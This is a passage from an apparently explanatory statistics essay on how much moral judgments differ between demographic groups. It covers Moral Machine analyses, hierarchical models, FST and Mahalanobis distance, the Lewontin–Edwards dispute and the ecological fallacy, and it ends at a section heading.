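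Very different populations could produce the 0.49 effect of a character's youth. The table describes three invented populations in which visitors spare the younger side in 74.5% of dilemmas. In all three, every demographic coefficient would be zero if each demographic group contained the same mix of people.

| How people choose | Chance that one person makes the same choice in two age dilemmas |
|---|---|
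| Everyone has a 74.5% chance of sparing the younger side each time | 62% |
| 49% always spare the younger side, and the rest choose at random | 74.5% |
| 74.5% always spare the younger side, and 25.5% always spare the older side | 100% |

In all three populations, two random people who judge the same dilemma have a 38% chance of disagreeing. This disagreement reflects no lasting difference between them in the first population, but comes entirely from a fixed moral divide in the last. Telling these two cases apart requires repeated answers from the same people.

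Each Moral Machine session includes two dilemmas about age, which provides some repetition. Awad and colleagues adjusted their standard errors for the similarity between one person's answers, but this adjustment does not show how much people differ. A visitor is also extremely unlikely to see the same dilemma twice, so someone who spares the young in one dilemma and the old in the next may be wavering, or may care more about who was crossing legally.

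Two answers also provide little information about a particular person. In the first population, where everyone has the same tendency to spare the younger side, 55.5% would spare the younger side both times, 6.5% would spare the older side both times, and 38% would do each once. A researcher might wrongly conclude that there were three kinds of people. The experiment provides more information about each person's preference between staying on course and swerving, because all 13 dilemmas involve that choice.

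Noise in single answers also affects the demographic comparison. If lasting differences between people account for 20% of the variance in answers to dilemmas about sex, the six-point gap between men and women accounts for about 0.4% of the variance in single answers but about 1.8% of the variance in lasting preferences. The 1.8% corresponds to d = 0.27 and an overlap of 89%, about the same as the typical gap in care on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Men and women would still be very similar, though less so than they appear from single answers.

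The small sex differences in the Moral Machine are also consistent with the larger ones in sacrificial dilemmas, which seem to come mostly from women's stronger aversion to causing harm. Moral Machine visitors decide what a car should do, and the car kills someone either way. An aversion to causing harm might be a reason to let the car stay on course, but it is little help in deciding whether to spare a woman or a man.

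### Estimating a person and a group together

Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, used Moral Machine data to estimate individual preferences as well as group averages. Their model represents each outcome by the number of survivors with each of 18 features, such as being young, old, female, a doctor or a passenger. Each person has a weight for every feature, and the value of an outcome to that person is the sum of each count multiplied by its weight.

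If *U* is the value of swerving minus the value of staying on course, the probability that the person chooses to swerve is 1/(1 + e^(−*U*)). This probability is 50% when the two outcomes are equally valuable (*U* = 0) and approaches 100% as swerving becomes more valuable.

In a hypothetical dilemma, swerving saves one child and staying on course saves two elderly people. One visitor gives each human a weight of 1, then adds 1 for each young person and subtracts 0.4 for each old one. Saving the child is worth 2 to her and saving the two elderly people is worth 1.2, so *U* is 0.8 and the probability that she chooses to swerve is 69%. Another visitor uses the same weights but adds nothing for youth. His *U* is −0.2, and the probability falls to 45%.

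The model then connects individuals to their group. Kim and colleagues assume that each person's weights come from a normal distribution:

*w*ᵢ ~ Normal(*w*ᵍ, Σᵍ)

Here *w*ᵢ lists person *i*'s 18 weights, *w*ᵍ lists the group's average weights, and Σᵍ is a covariance matrix. Its diagonal entries are the within-group variances, which show how much members differ in the weight they give each feature. The other entries show which weights vary together. For example, people who give unusual weight to saving infants may also give unusual weight to saving pregnant women.

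Kim and colleagues use Bayesian inference to estimate the individual weights, the group averages and the covariance matrix together from everyone's answers. The estimated within-group variance will be large if people's choices differ in consistent ways, and small if the differences look like random fluctuation around the group's average. A regression on demographic characteristics, by contrast, could find that men and women are alike on average without estimating how much either group varies.

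This structure leads to partial pooling, in which the estimate for each person combines that person's answers with the distribution in the group. The principle is easiest to see in a simpler case, where every answer measures the same preference. If *s* is the share of the variance in single answers that comes from lasting differences within the group, and *n* is the number of answers a person has given, then

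weight on the person's own answers = *s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*).

The rest of the weight goes to the group's average. The formula for the weight on a person's own answers is also the formula for the reliability of an average of *n* answers, so the more reliable those answers are, the more they count in the estimate.

| Share of variance from lasting differences | Weight on own answers after 2 | After 8 | After 50 |
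|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 30% | 72% |
| 20% | 33% | 67% | 93% |
| 50% | 67% | 89% | 98% |

Suppose a group spares the younger side 75% of the time, and a new member spares the older side in both of her first two dilemmas. We would estimate that she spares the younger side 0% of the time if we used only her answers, and 75% if we used only the group's average. With a share of 20%, partial pooling gives 50%. If she spared the older side in all of her first eight dilemmas, the estimate would fall to 25%.

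The table also shows that a group's average is a reasonable guide to its members when they hardly differ, since even eight answers from one person should then shift the estimate for that person only modestly. When members differ a lot, just two answers from the person already count for more than the average.

The covariance matrix lets Kim and colleagues' model infer more about a respondent from a short session, which has only two dilemmas for each attribute of the characters. If people who favor saving infants usually also favor saving pregnant women, a respondent's choice to save an infant changes the estimated weight they place on saving pregnant women.

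Kim and colleagues illustrated the model by fitting it to 1,287 answers from 99 Danish visitors. They show the estimated weights for three visitors alongside the group's average, and the weights vary noticeably. The individual estimates are uncertain because each is based on only 13 answers.

### Does knowing the individual improve predictions?

A better test of the model is whether it can predict answers that were not used to fit it. Kim and colleagues randomly selected 10,000 visitors who had completed a session and used their answers to the first 13 dilemmas. They drew samples of 4 to 128 people from this group, fitted the model to each person's first eight answers and predicted the other five.

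They compared the model with three simpler alternatives. The first used the same weights for everyone and treated each character type separately. The second also used the same weights for everyone, but applied them to features that several characters share, such as being old. The third estimated each person's weights without using data from anyone else.

The full model became more accurate as the sample grew and outperformed the alternatives. It did better than a model with a single set of weights for everyone, which suggests that people differ in ways that carry over from one dilemma to the next, since individual weights would not have helped if the differences were only noise. It also did better than estimating each person's weights separately, which shows that other people's answers are useful when each person has given only eight.

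The test does not show how much of this lasting variation lies between demographic groups, because Kim and colleagues treated each sample as a single group, whatever the members' sex, age or religion. They suggest countries, cultures and regions as possible groups, and a researcher could also use the same model to compare men with women or conservatives with progressives. Comparing the differences between groups' average weights with the variances within them would give standardized differences that exclude much of the noise in single answers.

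The differences that the model treats as lasting may also be temporary. All 13 answers came from one session, so a visitor's mood could affect both the answers used to fit the model and those used to test it. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's retest of sacrificial dilemmas, about a third of the variance in answers disappeared within a week.

The model also makes strong assumptions. It assumes that values add up, so saving a fifth child is worth as much as saving the first. The normal distribution has a single peak, so if half of a group cared greatly about whether pedestrians were crossing legally and the other half did not care at all, it would describe the group poorly and the average weight would represent almost no one.

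Response times offer some independent support for the model. Kim and colleagues analyzed 22,451 judgments by 1,727 visitors in the United States, leaving out responses that took more than two minutes. Visitors tended to answer more slowly when the model's predicted probability of swerving was close to 50%. This fits the idea that people find some choices nearly even, so two people who choose differently may both have been nearly indifferent.

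### Who played and who answered the survey

People found the Moral Machine themselves, often presumably because others had shared it online. The website attracted 2.3 million users. Most of those who completed the survey were men, had attended college and were in their 20s or 30s. Of the users aged 15 to 75 whose demographic information Awad and colleagues had, only 27% were women.

A young sample can make age seem less important. The age coefficient gives the change for one standard deviation of age, which covers fewer years when most respondents are in their 20s and 30s, so the same difference per year would produce a smaller coefficient than in the general population. Older people who play an online game about self-driving cars may also have more in common with younger players than with other people their age.

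Self-selection can also make groups look further apart than they are, as it did for liberals and conservatives on YourMorals.org. People probably visited the Moral Machine more out of curiosity about cars than interest in politics, so there is less reason to expect the same exaggeration. But the direction of the bias may differ between characteristics.

To check the effect of the unusual sample, Awad and colleagues reweighted their American respondents to match a large government survey on age, sex, income and education. They had no respondents for 20 of the 300 combinations of these characteristics, but those 20 covered less than 4% of the government sample. Reweighting left the direction and order of the AMCEs unchanged, except for the weak preference for pedestrians over passengers.

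Such stability is to be expected if the demographic gaps are small. Given the gap of 0.12 between the sexes, changing a sample from 71% to 50% men would raise the AMCE for sparing women by only about 0.03. The check cannot show whether the gaps are accurate, because it assumes that older women who played resemble older women who did not. Awad and colleagues also could not reweight for politics or religion, which the government data did not cover.

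Playing the game may also have affected respondents' survey answers, since they always judged 13 dilemmas first. Some had also seen a summary of their choices and how these compared with other people's. Awad and colleagues consider the risk low, but greater for political and religious views than for age or sex. Judging the dilemmas would not change the age someone reports, but it might change how they describe their religious views.

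### An option to treat everyone equally

Each dilemma in the Moral Machine requires a choice between two groups. A visitor who thinks a car should ignore age still has to spare either the younger or the older characters. The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray argued that this format makes people appear to prefer unequal treatment. When they added an option to treat both groups equally, most people chose it. In 2017, a German ethics commission had similarly proposed prohibiting any distinction between potential victims by personal features such as age.

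The Moral Machine researchers replied that Bigman and Gray had worded the equality option too attractively, since a car that treats children and the elderly equally could also be described as one that kills them indiscriminately. In Bigman and Gray's second study, which used less favorable wording, the share choosing equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower on half of the questions.

Cosmos' *How morally egalitarian are we?* describes unpublished data from the researchers. After their session, visitors could adjust nine sliders, one for each attribute, and place a slider in the middle to treat both sides equally. The results still showed clear preferences for saving humans, more lives, the young and the law-abiding.

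The sliders are also biased, because they started at positions that reflected the visitor's earlier choices. Someone who wanted equal treatment often had to move them, while anyone who left them alone seemed to confirm a preference. These starting positions probably understate support for equality, whereas attractive wording probably exaggerates it. Both methods still suggest that the forced choices overstate how many people want the car to discriminate by sex, fitness or social status.

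A gap between demographic groups can come from a minority in each group. Suppose 20% of women and 8% of men always spare the female side, and everyone else ignores sex and in effect chooses at random. Women would then spare the female side in 60% of dilemmas and men in 54%, which produces the six-point gap. Yet 80% of women and 92% of men would agree that sex should make no difference, and no one would favor men.

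### The Classic mode

Besides the crash dilemmas, the Moral Machine has a Classic mode with the Switch, Loop and Footbridge versions of the trolley problem, shown in the same visual format but with different icons and sepia colors. Awad and colleagues left the Classic mode answers out of their 2018 article, but the later trolley study of 70,000 participants in 42 countries was based on them.

The Classic mode is better suited to comparing countries than to explaining demographic differences. In all three of its dilemmas, the sacrifice saves more people than it kills, so researchers cannot use the answers to separate concern for outcomes from aversion to causing harm.

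The samples in some countries would also be too small. The study included countries with as few as 200 answers per dilemma. If half of those answers came from women and opinion was evenly divided, the margin of error for the gap between men and women would be about 14 percentage points, more than twice the six-point gap in the crash dilemmas.

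## Several groupings and many judgments taken together

The Moral Machine regressions included six characteristics of the respondent at once, but most studies compare groups of one kind on one judgment at a time. A 70-year-old woman who attends church every week and votes Republican belongs to four groups, and her view of abortion might be much easier to predict from all four than from one. Her views on forty subjects might also make it easy to guess which groups she belongs to, even if any single view would be a weak clue.

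### Why the shares do not add up

In the meta-analyses of moral foundations scores, religiosity accounts for 26% of the variance in purity and political ideology for 13%. The two together account for less than 39%, because religious people tend to be conservative and the two characteristics partly explain the same differences. For two characteristics, the joint share of variance is

R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²),

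where r₁ and r₂ are the correlations of each characteristic with the judgment, and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other.

For purity, the correlation is 0.51 with religiosity (r₁) and 0.36 with conservatism (r₂). If religiosity and conservatism have a correlation of 0.3, together they account for 31% of the variation in purity judgments. Of this, 18 points belong to religiosity alone and 5 to conservatism alone. The remaining 8 points can't be assigned to either from the correlations, since someone might be conservative because of their religion, or have joined a strict church because of their politics.

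Two characteristics can also explain more together than the sum of what they explain separately. More religious people score slightly higher on care (a correlation of 0.09), while conservatives score slightly lower (−0.15). Since religious people are more often conservative, each tendency partly masks the other. The shares of variation they explain separately add up to 3.1%, but with the same correlation of 0.3 between religiosity and conservatism, they jointly explain 4.3%. These figures are illustrations rather than estimates, because the correlations come from different sets of samples.

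### Interactions between characteristics

The formula assumes that religiosity shifts a woman's judgment as much as a man's. If it doesn't, sex and religiosity interact. Suppose these percentages of four equally large groups accept abortion:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Religious | 30% | 40% |
| Not religious | 80% | 70% |

Overall, 55% of women and 55% of men accept abortion, so sex alone explains none of the variance. Religion alone explains 16%, and sex and religion together explain only slightly more, 17%. The increase arises because women are stricter than men among the religious and more lenient among the rest. A study that compared only women with men would not show this pattern.

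Small combinations of groups usually can't explain much additional variance. Suppose that age, sex and religiosity are independent and each split a population in half, so young religious women make up an eighth of it. If they differed from everyone else by half a standard deviation, this difference would account for 2.7% of the variance. Nearly half of that would already appear in the separate averages for young people, religious people and women, so adding interactions to a model would explain only about 1.5% more. The difference can still matter to anyone who wants to know what young religious women think.

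Interactions among many characteristics are also hard to detect. Eleven groupings with five categories each would produce nearly 49 million combinations, while a national survey might interview two or three thousand people.

### Eleven groupings in the General Social Survey

Desmet and Wacziarg (2018), in *The Cultural Divide*, made the broadest comparison of groupings within one country. They used answers to 76 questions about values and attitudes that the General Social Survey asked regularly between 1972 and 2016. They calculated FST, the share of disagreement that lies between groups, for eleven ways of dividing Americans.

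| Grouping | Average FST, 1972–2016 | 1972–73 | 1996–98 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 2.4% | 3.0% | 1.9% | 2.2% |
| Religion | 2.1% | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| Age | 1.8% | 2.5% | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| Family income | 1.8% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 1.7% |
| Work status | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| Ethnicity | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| Region | 1.5% | 1.9% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Party | 1.4% | 1.6% | 1.3% | 2.3% |
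| Race | 1.1% | 1.2% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Urban or rural | 1.1% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Sex | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.5% |

For every grouping, at least 97% of the disagreement was within groups. Over the whole period, two randomly chosen Americans gave different answers to a typical question about 49.3% of the time, compared with about 48.6% for two people with the same party affiliation.

An average over all 76 questions understates the division on contested moral issues, which helps explain why the figure for party is only 1.4%, compared with roughly 30% between Democrats and Republicans on abortion in Gallup's poll. The questions include 12 about confidence and power, 11 about national spending, and others about life satisfaction, while FST tends to be higher on morally charged subjects. Averaged over all eleven groupings, it was about 1.4 percentage points higher for questions about sex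 and sexual orientation than for the study's single question about marriage, and about 2.5 points higher for free speech. Another reason for the gap between the two party figures is that the parties were closer together for much of the study period than they are now.

Most of the divides narrowed between the early 1970s and the late 1990s. The divides by party and religion then widened the most, and by 2016 they had the highest FST of the eleven groupings. The published version, *The Cultural Divide* (Desmet and Wacziarg, 2021), has data to 2018 and reports the same pattern, with growing divides by religion and political orientation and flat or shrinking ones by sex and between urban and rural areas.

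Sorting could explain much of the growth in the party divide. According to UCLA Anderson Review, later research by Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg supports this explanation. They found that the parties had come to match clusters of people with similar values, and that these clusters existed before the parties realigned. In ProMarket, Desmet and Wacziarg suggest that a lack of contact may also widen the party divide, since members of different parties can avoid each other in daily life, while men and women mostly cannot.

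Desmet and Wacziarg also ran a regression for each question in each period with all eleven groupings included. Together, the groupings explained an average of 13.5% of the variation in answers. This share fell from 15.5% in 1972–73 to 11.4% in 1996–98, then rose to 15.1% in 2016.

They then removed one grouping at a time and recorded how far the share fell. These drops measure what each grouping contributes that the other ten cannot, and they average 1.3 points for religion, 1.1 for party, 1.0 for age and 0.4 for sex. All eleven sum to only 8.9 points. The other 4.6 points of the joint share belong to no single grouping, because several of them explain the same differences. Adding up the eleven FST values would give 16.9%, which is too high because it counts the shared part more than once. (The comparison is rough, since FST and R² differ for questions with more than two answers.)

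The 13.5% is probably slightly too high as a measure of real differences, because the regressions were scored on the same people used to fit them. With around 50 categories in the model and 2,500 respondents, the groupings would appear to explain about 2% of the variance even if they had nothing to do with the answers. On the other hand, the regressions left out interactions, which Desmet and Wacziarg suggest studying in later work. In their example, Black women could have drifted apart from white men even if women as a whole had not drifted apart from men.

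### Predicting votes from demographics

A stricter test is to predict the answers of people whose data were not used to fit the model. Kim and Zilinsky (2022), in *Division Does Not Imply Predictability*, did this for American presidential elections from 1952 to 2020. For each election, they fitted models to 80% of the respondents in a national survey and predicted whether the other 20% had voted for the Democrat or the Republican. Predictions based on age, sex, race, education and income were correct 63.9% of the time for vote choice and 63.4% of the time for whether someone identified as a Democrat or a Republican.

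A coin toss would predict a voter's choice correctly half the time. Going by the official results, always guessing the candidate who won more votes nationally would be right for about 54% of two-party voters in an average election of this period, and for about 62% in the landslide of 1972. Five demographic facts about a voter therefore improve on the best uninformed guess by about ten percentage points. They predict the vote about as well as a single trait on which the two parties' voters differed by d = 0.71.

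Adding religion, church attendance, marital status, region and other characteristics raised the accuracy only to 67.4%. Accuracy did not increase significantly between 1952 and 2020, although a different measure of how well the models separated the two sides rose a little.

Commentary on elections can give the opposite impression because it focuses on one characteristic at a time. White men whose education ended with high school are more likely to vote Republican than women of color with college degrees, but most voters do not belong to such different groups. One divide can also widen while another narrows. Kim and Zilinsky suggest that between 2012 and 2020 Americans became more divided by education and less by race, so voters as a whole were no easier to predict.

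The study also offers some evidence about interactions, because Kim and Zilinsky used two kinds of model. A basic logistic regression adds up the separate effects of the characteristics. A random forest combines many decision trees, which split people by one characteristic and then split the resulting groups by another, so it can detect that education matters more for some races than for others. The random forests produced the 63.9%, and the regressions did slightly better at 64.5%. If interactions among these five characteristics had strongly influenced votes, the forests should have predicted votes better than the regressions did. With only one survey's respondents to train on, though, the forests could easily have missed weaker interactions.

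A vote is not a moral judgment, but the result helps to interpret the moral gap between the parties. In Gallup's poll, 73% of Democrats called abortion acceptable and about 82% of Republicans did not. If demographics completely determined people's views on abortion, we could work out each person's view from their demographics, guess that those who accept abortion are Democrats and the rest Republicans, and be right about 77.5% of the time. Kim and Zilinsky's models were right only 63% to 67% of the time, so a large part of the party gap on abortion must be between people who are demographically alike.

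### Many small gaps at once

Combining judgments can make groups look much further apart. The usual measure of the overall difference is the Mahalanobis distance, D, which extends the standardized difference to several judgments at once:

D² = (m₁ − m₂)ᵀ S⁻¹ (m₁ − m₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ list each group's average on every judgment, and S is the within-group covariance matrix, which records how much people in the same group vary on each judgment and how their judgments vary together. With only one judgment, D equals d (without its sign). With two, whose correlation within the groups is r, the formula becomes

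D² = (d₁² + d₂² − 2r·d₁·d₂) / (1 − r²).

If the judgments are uncorrelated within the groups, D² is simply the sum of the squared d values. Suppose two equally large groups differ by d = 0.3 on every judgment:

| Number of judgments | Between-group share of each | D | Overlap of the combined profiles | Correct guesses of a person's group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.30 | 88% | 56% |
| 10 | 2% | 0.95 | 64% | 68% |
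| 40 | 2% | 1.90 | 34% | 83% |
| 100 | 2% | 3.00 | 13% | 93% |

The share of variance that lies between the groups stays near 2% however many judgments are added, because each new judgment varies as much between individuals as the others. But with more judgments we can guess a person's group far more accurately, because averaging cancels out most individual peculiarities, as it did for the ratings of ten acts. Averaging forty judgments cuts the standard deviation within each group from 1 to 0.16, so the difference of 0.3 between the group averages becomes about 1.9 standard deviations.

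### When judgments are correlated

Real moral judgments are correlated, which can greatly reduce the information each new one adds. If every pair of the forty judgments had a correlation of 0.2 within the groups, D would be only 0.64, and we would guess a person's group correctly 63% of the time. Asking a thousand more questions of the same kind would barely help, because someone who gives strict answers to all of them might belong to the stricter group or might just be a strict person.

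Correlation has the opposite effect when the gaps are in different directions. If the first group were stricter on twenty of the judgments and more lenient on the other twenty, the same correlation would raise D to 2.12 and correct guesses to 86%. We could then subtract each person's answers on one set of twenty from their answers on the other, which would cancel out their general strictness and leave the difference between the groups.

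Equality and proportionality, two scores from the newer version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, are a simple example of this. In the American sample, women scored about 0.32 standard deviations higher on equality and men about 0.28 higher on proportionality. If the two scores were uncorrelated within each sex, D would be 0.43. If the correlation were 0.3, D would be 0.51, because valuing equality much more than proportionality would be more unusual and so better evidence of a person's sex. If the correlation were −0.3, D would be 0.37.

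We can apply the same method to all five scores from the original questionnaire. The political gaps below come from the meta-analysis by Castilla-Estévez and the sex gaps from Atari and colleagues' second sample. For the last column, we assume a correlation of 0.5 between care and fairness and between each pair of loyalty, authority and purity, and no correlation between the two sets.

| Groups | Correct guesses from the best single foundation | From all five, if uncorrelated | From all five, if correlated |
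|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals and conservatives | 66% | 76% | 70% |
| Women and men | 55% | 57% | 56% |

Using five moral foundations instead of one only modestly improves how well researchers can tell political groups apart, and it hardly helps them tell women from men. To identify people's sex from their moral views, researchers would need to ask many more questions, on subjects where the answers do not all reflect the same few attitudes.

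D also has a weakness as a measure of how different two groups are. Adding a judgment can never make the true D smaller, so a researcher may eventually get a large D just by adding more judgments. Chance differences between samples inflate the estimate further. If researchers compared 100 women and 100 men on forty uncorrelated judgments, and the sexes did not truly differ on any of them, the estimated D would typically be about 1. A large D is therefore more convincing when the same judgments also help to predict which group people belong to, in a sample that was not used to calculate it.

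### The same dispute in genetics

Geneticists have argued about this contrast between individual traits and combined ones for decades. Lewontin (1972) studied variation in 17 genes, including those for the major blood groups, across human populations that he sorted into seven groups he called races. On average, 85.4% of the genetic diversity was within local populations, 8.3% was between populations of the same race, and 6.3% was between races. He concluded that racial classification had "virtually no genetic or taxonomic significance" and that nothing justified its continued use.

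Edwards (2003), in *Human genetic diversity*, accepted Lewontin's figures but rejected his conclusion. In his example, 30% of one population and 70% of another carry a certain form of a gene. About 84% of the variance is then within the populations, close to Lewontin's figure, and guessing someone's population from this gene would be wrong 30% of the time. Using five such genes lowers the error rate to about 16%. With a hundred, people in one population carry the form at 30 genes on average and people in the other at 70, with a standard deviation of about 4.6. Hardly anyone is near the midpoint, so almost no guesses are wrong, even though 84% of the variance in each gene is still within the populations.

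Edwards argued that Lewontin had overlooked the correlations between genes. In Edwards's example, the genes are independent within each population and become correlated only when the two populations are pooled. A person with one population's typical form of a gene is more likely to come from that population, and so to have its typical forms of the other genes too. The forty moral judgments are likewise uncorrelated within each group, but any two of them have a correlation of 0.02 in the combined population because the groups differ on both.

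Lewontin and Edwards were both right about what they calculated. Lewontin found that little of the variation in a typical gene is between groups. Edwards showed that many genes together can identify someone's group even so, which means Lewontin's conclusion about classification doesn't follow from his percentages. But being able to identify someone's group doesn't show that the classification is useful or important.

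But Edwards went too far in denying that two people from one group are almost as different as two people from the whole world. In his own example, two people from the same population differ at 42 of the 100 genes on average, and two people drawn at random from both populations combined differ at 50. Whether 42 is "almost" 50 is a matter of judgment. With gaps as small as d = 0.3, the figures would be about 49 and 50, and it would be hard to deny that they are almost the same.

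Edwards also showed that a computer could find his two populations without being told who belonged to which, because people from the same population have noticeably more genes in common. This does not apply to the moral example, because each gene in his example differs between the populations by the equivalent of d = 0.87, almost three times the gap assumed for the moral judgments. With forty judgments and gaps of 0.3, two people from the same group are only slightly more alike than two people from different groups, so no clusters would stand out. A computer could then identify someone's group from their moral views only if it first had the views of many people whose group is known.

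### Guessing Americans' groups from their attitudes

In *Coming apart?*, Bertrand and Kamenica (2020) used this kind of guessing to measure how much American groups differ culturally. They trained models on 70% of their data and used them to guess each person's group in the remaining 30%. They made the two groups in each comparison equally large, so guessing at random would be right half the time. If the models extract all the information in the data, the share of correct guesses equals 100% minus half the overlap between the groups' combined profiles, so 75% correct would mean an overlap of 50%.

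Bertrand and Kamenica studied social attitudes using 83 questions that the General Social Survey had asked in 18 years between 1976 and 2016. From people's answers, they tried to guess whether each person had a high or low income, had more or less education, was a man or a woman, was white or nonwhite, and was liberal or conservative. When guessing ideology, they left out party affiliation and presidential votes because these would have made the task too easy.

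Over the four decades, it became easier to guess people's ideology from their social attitudes and, to a lesser extent, their income. Sex, race and education showed no comparable trend. The American Economic Association's *Cultural division in the United States* (2023) describes the change for ideology as the most prominent divergence in the study, which also covered media habits, purchases, use of time and babies' names.

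Their television results show how weak clues add up. In 2009, the program that best distinguished liberals from conservatives was *The O'Reilly Factor*, a conservative talk show. Whether someone watched it predicted their ideology correctly 57% of the time, while the full list of programs they watched predicted it correctly 71% of the time. The models could predict a person's sex almost perfectly from their purchases, even after Bertrand and Kamenica removed every purchase that identified sex more than 75% of the time by itself.

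The attitude figures are probably underestimates. For income, each year's guesses relied on only 394 survey respondents, too few for a model to learn every useful pattern in 83 questions. This affects trends less than levels, because Bertrand and Kamenica used the same number of people and the same questions every year.

Bertrand and Kamenica contrast their findings with Desmet and Wacziarg's, mainly because averaging FST over separate questions ignores the correlations between answers. The two measures can also rank individual questions differently, because FST gives more weight to a given gap when almost everyone agrees. Suppose nobody in one group and 5% of another approve of a rare practice, while 10% of the first group and 20% of the second approve of a different one. FST is 2.6% for the rare practice and 2.0% for the other, so by that measure the groups are more divided over the rare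 one. But a person's answer about the rare practice would identify their group only 52.5% of the time, compared with 55% for the other.

The two studies differ less on politics than they appear to. Desmet and Wacziarg found that the party divide had grown on about half of their questions, and Bertrand and Kamenica found that ideology had become easier to guess. Their agreement is reassuring because they used very different methods, although both relied on the same survey.

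### Guessing in both directions

When two groups differ by d = 0.3 on one judgment, we can correctly guess a person's group from their answer 56% of the time, and we can guess from their group whether their answer is above or below the overall average just as often. With forty such judgments, we can combine the answers to guess the group correctly 83% of the time. Our guesses about each answer are still only 56% accurate, because we still have only the person's group to base them on.

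We may therefore be able to identify a person's group from their many moral views, even though we can predict little about any one view from their group. Two groups' members need not be far apart to be easy to identify. Measured across all forty judgments, two members of different groups are only about 2% further apart on average than two members of the same group.

Even forty judgments may not reveal whether someone belongs to a small group. If a religious minority makes up 5% of a country, always guessing that a person belongs to the majority is right 95% of the time. Using all forty judgments, with D = 1.90, raises this only to about 96%. With the best guesses, about a quarter of the minority's members would be correctly identified, and about three in ten of the people classified as minority members would belong to the majority.

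## What is lost when a group's average or majority stands for its members

Suppose 60% of group A and 45% of group B approve of an act. A newspaper might report that A supports the act and B opposes it. This is group-level representation, in which one value, here the majority view, stands for every member. Taken literally, the report implies that members of the same group always agree and members of different groups always disagree.

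| Two people picked at random | Chance that they disagree if everyone holds their group's majority view | Actual chance that they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Both from A | 0% | 48% |
| Both from B | 0% | 49.5% |
| One from each group | 100% | 51% |

Suppose 60% of group A and 45% of group B approve of an act. The chance that two randomly chosen members of A disagree about it is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. For one person from each group, the chance is 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.51. Someone from A is therefore only 3 percentage points more likely to disagree with a member of B than with another member of A.

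The newspaper's readers would be nearly right about how much people disagree overall. If everyone held their group's majority view, two people picked from the combined population would disagree 50% of the time, and the actual figure is 49.9%. But the readers would think all of this disagreement was between the groups, when nearly all of it is within them.

A group's majority view can also flip when opinion hardly changes. If approval in B rose from 45% to 51%, the chance that a member of A and a member of B disagree would fall only from 51% to 49.8%. But the newspaper, which had earlier reported that the groups were opposed, would now report that both support the act.

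### How much variation averages keep

Reporting the two percentages, 60% and 45%, avoids these mistakes. Averages mislead when researchers use them to describe individuals, for example by giving every member of A a score of 0.60 because individual answers aren't available.

A person's rating of an act is the sum of three parts: the population's average, the difference between the group's average and the population's, and the difference between the person's own rating and the group's average. The personal differences average zero within each group, so they are uncorrelated with the group differences, and the variances of the two add up to the total variance. Replacing each person's rating with the group's average removes the personal differences and keeps the group differences, so the fraction of variance that remains is the between-group share.

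In the example with A and B, that share is 2.3%. If women average 6 and men 5 on a ten-point scale, with a standard deviation of 2 within each sex, giving everyone the average rating for their sex would lower the population's standard deviation from 2.06 to 0.5. Using group averages for the eleven groupings in the General Social Survey would remove at least 97% of the disagreement on a typical question.

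More is lost when a description covers several judgments. Suppose that 60% of a group approve of each of ten acts. If people's views of one act were unrelated to their views of the others, only 0.6% of members would hold the majority view on all ten (0.6 to the tenth power). If a single attitude determined all ten answers, 60% would. Real groups fall somewhere in between, and the ten percentages alone don't show where.

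### The ecological fallacy

Group averages can also mislead researchers about how two characteristics are related in individuals. The sociologist W. S. Robinson demonstrated this in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), using data from the 1930 US census. At the time, many studies of crime, voting and birth rates correlated area averages because data on individuals were not available.

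Among the 97 million people aged 10 and over, about 16% of Black people and 3% of white people were illiterate, as were 10% of immigrants and 3% of people born in the country. Robinson calculated how strongly race and immigrant status were each correlated with illiteracy among individuals, then did the same using the percentages for states and for the country's nine census divisions.

| Correlation with illiteracy | Individuals | 48 states | Nine divisions |
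|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| Being foreign-born | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

Race accounted for only about 4% of the variance in literacy among individuals, and 84% of Black Americans were literate. But someone who saw only the figures for the nine divisions might have concluded that race almost determined whether a person could read.

For immigrants, even the direction of the correlation across divisions was wrong. Immigrants were more likely than others to be illiterate, but the divisions with more immigrants had less illiteracy. This was because immigrants had mostly settled in parts of the country where schooling was better, and few lived in the South, where illiteracy was highest.

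Researchers now call this kind of mistaken inference the ecological fallacy. Kurz (2019), in *Individuals are not small groups, II*, traces the idea to at least a 1939 paper by the psychologist E. L. Thorndike. Kurz stresses that the inference can fail even for the people whose answers went into the averages.

Robinson also gave the exact relation between the two kinds of correlation. Rearranged, it is

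r = η₁η₂ · r_b + √(1 − η₁²) · √(1 − η₂²) · r_w.

Here r is the correlation among all individuals, r_b the correlation between the group averages, and r_w the typical correlation among members of the same group. The between-group shares of the variance in the two characteristics are η₁² and η₂².

Averages of moral judgments therefore usually reveal very little about individuals. If 2% of the variation in each of two judgments lies between groups, the formula becomes r = 0.02 · r_b + 0.98 · r_w. For example, average acceptance of divorce and average acceptance of the death penalty might correlate perfectly across age groups (r_b = 1), while within every age group, people who accept divorce are slightly less likely to accept the death penalty (r_w = −0.2). The correlation among all individuals would then be −0.18. A researcher who had only the averages would wrongly conclude that people who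 accept divorce are more likely to accept the death penalty.

The opposite mistake is to ignore the places and groups that individuals belong to. Subramanian, Jones and colleagues (2009), in *Revisiting Robinson*, call this the individualistic fallacy. They reanalyzed the 1930 data with a statistical model of both people and places. A Black child's chance of learning to read depended heavily on the schools and segregation laws of the state where the child lived, which a single national correlation hides. In an account from Harvard Medical School, coauthor Nancy Krieger says that researchers have to consider the individual and the context together.

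This matters for moral judgment too. Muslims in Indonesia and Israel, for example, differ widely on abortion. An average for each country would show that difference but not explain it.

### Tasks that need only an average, and tasks that need more

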